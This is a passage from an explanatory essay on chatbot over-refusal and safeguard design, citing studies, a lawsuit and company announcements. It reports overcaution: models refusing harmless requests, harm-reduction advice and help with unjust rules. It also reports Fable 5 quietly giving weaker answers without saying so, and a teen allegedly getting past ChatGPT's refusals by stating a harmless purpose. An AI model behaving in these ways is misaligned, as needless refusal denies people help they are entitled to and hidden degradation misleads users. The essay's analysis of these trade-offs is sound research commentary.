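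Students who said they had permission got more refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements from the same tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat claims of authority as a trick, because attackers make them too. Honest users therefore learn the wrong lesson, that they get more help by giving less context. The models are now old, and a 2026 model may respond differently.

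There is much less evidence about fiction. The participant with the gory scene is a real example, but one case isn't enough to tell how often chatbots obstruct novelists. Fiction also poses a special problem for safeguards, because a villain's instructions would work just as well outside the story. Writers seldom need the instructions to work, so a chatbot can often help with the fear, the dialogue and the aftermath while leaving out the procedure.

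Harm reduction means helping people who take drugs, or do something else risky, to do it less dangerously. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives an example in which a model refuses to compare the effects of two illegal drugs for a user with a known drug addiction, because this could encourage drug use. That refusal might protect someone in recovery, but someone who is going to take one of the drugs tonight doesn't get information that could prevent an overdose.

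A model can also lack such information because its makers removed it from the training data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), reviewers read sentences that safety filters would delete and marked 76 to keep because they contained practical advice. One reviewer warned that removing such a sentence would deprive people with a health condition of useful information. The paper also cites research finding that online platforms removed harm-reduction advice but left drug advertising up. Rewording a request can't recover information the model never learned, so people who need it have to look elsewhere.

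### Rules that may not deserve obedience

The requests in the tests above are harmless, and the ideal model treats them that way. Pattison and colleagues instead studied requests to break rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. For example, a journalist might want to evade an authoritarian government's censors, or a tenant might want to avoid a housing policy that discriminates against families.

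The researchers had a model write 1,290 cases, based on a classification from political philosophy and inspired by complaints in online forums. They kept only cases where a moderate, impartial person would immediately see the injustice, plus a control group in which the rule was fair. They then tested 18 model versions from seven families. The models failed to help in 75.4% of the cases with a defective rule. They helped with only 4.2% of the controls, so they took some account of whether the rule was fair.

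Some refusals had another justification, because 57% of the cases with a defective rule required knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models also failed to help in 59.6% of the remaining cases. They often discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined.

These figures don't measure over-refusal in the usual sense. Pattison and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it offered sympathy and legal alternatives but no way to break the rule. A tenant facing discrimination may be better off with a complaint to a regulator than with advice on deceiving the landlord. The cases were also written to make the injustice plain, whereas a real chatbot gets only one side of a dispute and can't check it.

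A more permissive model would not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped in 58% of the cases with a defective rule, more than any other model, but it also helped users break a fair rule in a third of the controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped in fewer than 11% of the defective-rule cases. The study had no human users, so it can't show whether such refusals lead to jailbreaking. But a user who is told that a rule is unfair but gets no help with it has more reason than most to consider the refusal excessive.

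### What else a user loses

Someone who disguises a request to get past a refusal may also hide it from scanning software and from human reviewers who might have helped. If a frightened person presents a question as academic, the chatbot has less reason to add a warning or ask whether they are safe.

Users can lose much more protection by leaving for another service than by rewording a refused request, so even a very low rate of over-refusal can remove all of one person's protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has 1,000 conversations with a chatbot in a year. It refuses five harmless requests, and two other conversations take place during a personal crisis. If the user rewords the five requests, the safeguards still cover the two crisis conversations, where they matter most. If the refusals annoy the user enough to switch completely, the safeguards no longer cover any of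 the user's conversations, including those two.

Some evidence suggests that people switch chatbots because of safeguards. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, and he was describing developers rather than people in distress. Nobody has counted how many people leave a chatbot because of refusals, or what they use instead.

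Some users may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the original company's monitoring. The strongest ones are too large for most home computers, so a home user would have to run a smaller, weaker model or pay a company to run a large one, and that company might have its own rules and monitoring.

Open-weight models vary widely in how often they refuse requests. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused about 95% of requests, more than any other model. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused only about 1% of the time, even when the researchers asked for help that any well-designed model should withhold. People who download a model can also retrain it to stop refusing. A user who wants to ask about a medicine may therefore end up with a model that will discuss anything, running on a computer where no one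 will notice if the user is in crisis.

### When the person asking is in danger

The main argument against making refusals easier to overcome is that people in danger can also say their request is legitimate. A chatbot can't identify who is typing, so an explanation that gets a novelist past the safeguard will also work for someone who isn't writing a novel. Anthropic similarly warns that, in biology, sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

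Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he confided in ChatGPT over several months, that it gave him harmful information, and that he got past some of its refusals by giving a harmless purpose for his questions. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged many of his messages but nobody stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Neither side's claims are court findings.

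If the family's account is right, the safeguard failed because it was too easy to satisfy. He was still using ChatGPT, so excessive strictness had not driven him to a less protected service. The case suggests that chatbots should not take a user's stated purpose at face value, especially when earlier messages point to a crisis. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, even though those give a chatbot the most evidence about the user.

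A novelist who meets a needless refusal loses some time, while the wrong answer to someone in crisis may contribute to a death. A company can reasonably refuse many honest people to protect one person in danger, if the refusal does protect that person. A bare refusal may not, if it ends the conversation and the person looks for the information elsewhere. The chatbot might protect them better by continuing to talk and offering support while withholding dangerous details, but there is little evidence on what people at risk do after each kind of response.

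### Partial answers and explained refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react to different refusals. They recruited 480 US adults, who each took part in eight short exchanges and rated the response to each one. The researchers supplied the questions, the answers and a motive to imagine. In one example, the participant asks for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to adapt them to offend people. There were five kinds of response:

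- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal that offers related information instead;
- a partial answer, with general information but nothing specific enough to act on;
- a full answer.

Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals with a reason or an alternative fell between the two, and giving a reason mainly made the chatbot seem more open. This suggests that people minded going without an answer more than they minded how the chatbot refused. If reactance were the main problem, a polite explanation should have helped more.

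The participants had no real need for the answers, and the experiment recorded their opinions rather than their behaviour. It measured how willing they were to use the chatbot again, but not whether they would reword the question or switch to another chatbot. Annoyance at a refusal also doesn't show that a user's motive is harmless, since participants reacted even more negatively when they imagined a malicious motive than when they imagined a harmless one.

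Zheng and colleagues also designed the partial answers to be vague, with no indication that anything was missing. A person asking about a dangerous drug combination could easily mistake such an answer for a complete one and act on it. Users may also resent the deception once they discover it. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash in June when Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to some requests, a restriction that affected AI researchers and developers. Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that a tool should either do what they asked or tell them that it wouldn't.

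A better partial answer would give the general information and say what it leaves out. Someone asking about a drug combination could learn that it is dangerous, what the warning signs are and when to call an ambulance, and would know that the chatbot had withheld the rest. The experiment didn't test openly partial answers, so their advantage over a flat refusal may be smaller than the results suggest. They also have a security weakness, because a determined person can ask many partial questions and combine the answers.

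Companies seem to be moving toward partial answers. Zheng and colleagues examined nine models and found that partial answers were less common than other kinds of refusal, and that the systems that score answers during training often ranked them low. By May 2026, Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models they tested tended to give limited help, with caveats, on the riskiest requests.

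### Narrower filters and verified access

A more accurate filter spares many users a refusal without requiring them to do anything. The biology update did this for ordinary medical questions. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but didn't publish how many it misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from greater accuracy rather than greater leniency.

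Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a similar change in computer security. The average user of Claude Code should see about 60% fewer interruptions from the security filter, partly because a policy change lets Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in software, though not develop ways to exploit them. The system still sends older models some other tasks that both attackers and defenders perform.

For professionals who need more, Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in either security or the life sciences. Two programmes, one for each field, vet applicants for access. Anthropic developed the life sciences one with the US government. At first, only a group of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic said it planned to expand access, including to partners abroad.

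Vetting addresses the problem that Campbell and colleagues found. A model can't check a student's claim to be defending a network, but a company can check an applicant's employer and record the result. An honest professional then has no reason to hide the purpose of a request, and an attacker can't get the same access just by claiming to be a researcher.

The drawback is that applicants must say who they are. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what proof they have to provide, but OpenAI's check on organisations already involves a physical ID. Most adults in the age-check experiment refused to photograph an identity document. A security company has much more to gain than someone watching film clips, and its staff may be used to background checks, so a much larger share of professionals will probably agree. Those who don't may choose an open-weight model, which they can use without proving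 who they are.

Misuse by an employee or a password thief also does more damage when the account is verified, so looser refusals require closer monitoring. Anthropic is introducing a system for business customers that keeps their data in cloud storage they control and, by default, leaves any human review to them. This should reduce objections to being watched, but a customer may then be responsible for investigating its own staff.

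Vetting does little for people whose need is personal. Novelists, drug users and parents of children with rare diseases have no credentials to show for it, and neither would the patients who built their own insulin systems. Many of these people also have strong reasons to remain anonymous. They will still depend on how ordinary chatbots respond to alarming questions from unverified users.
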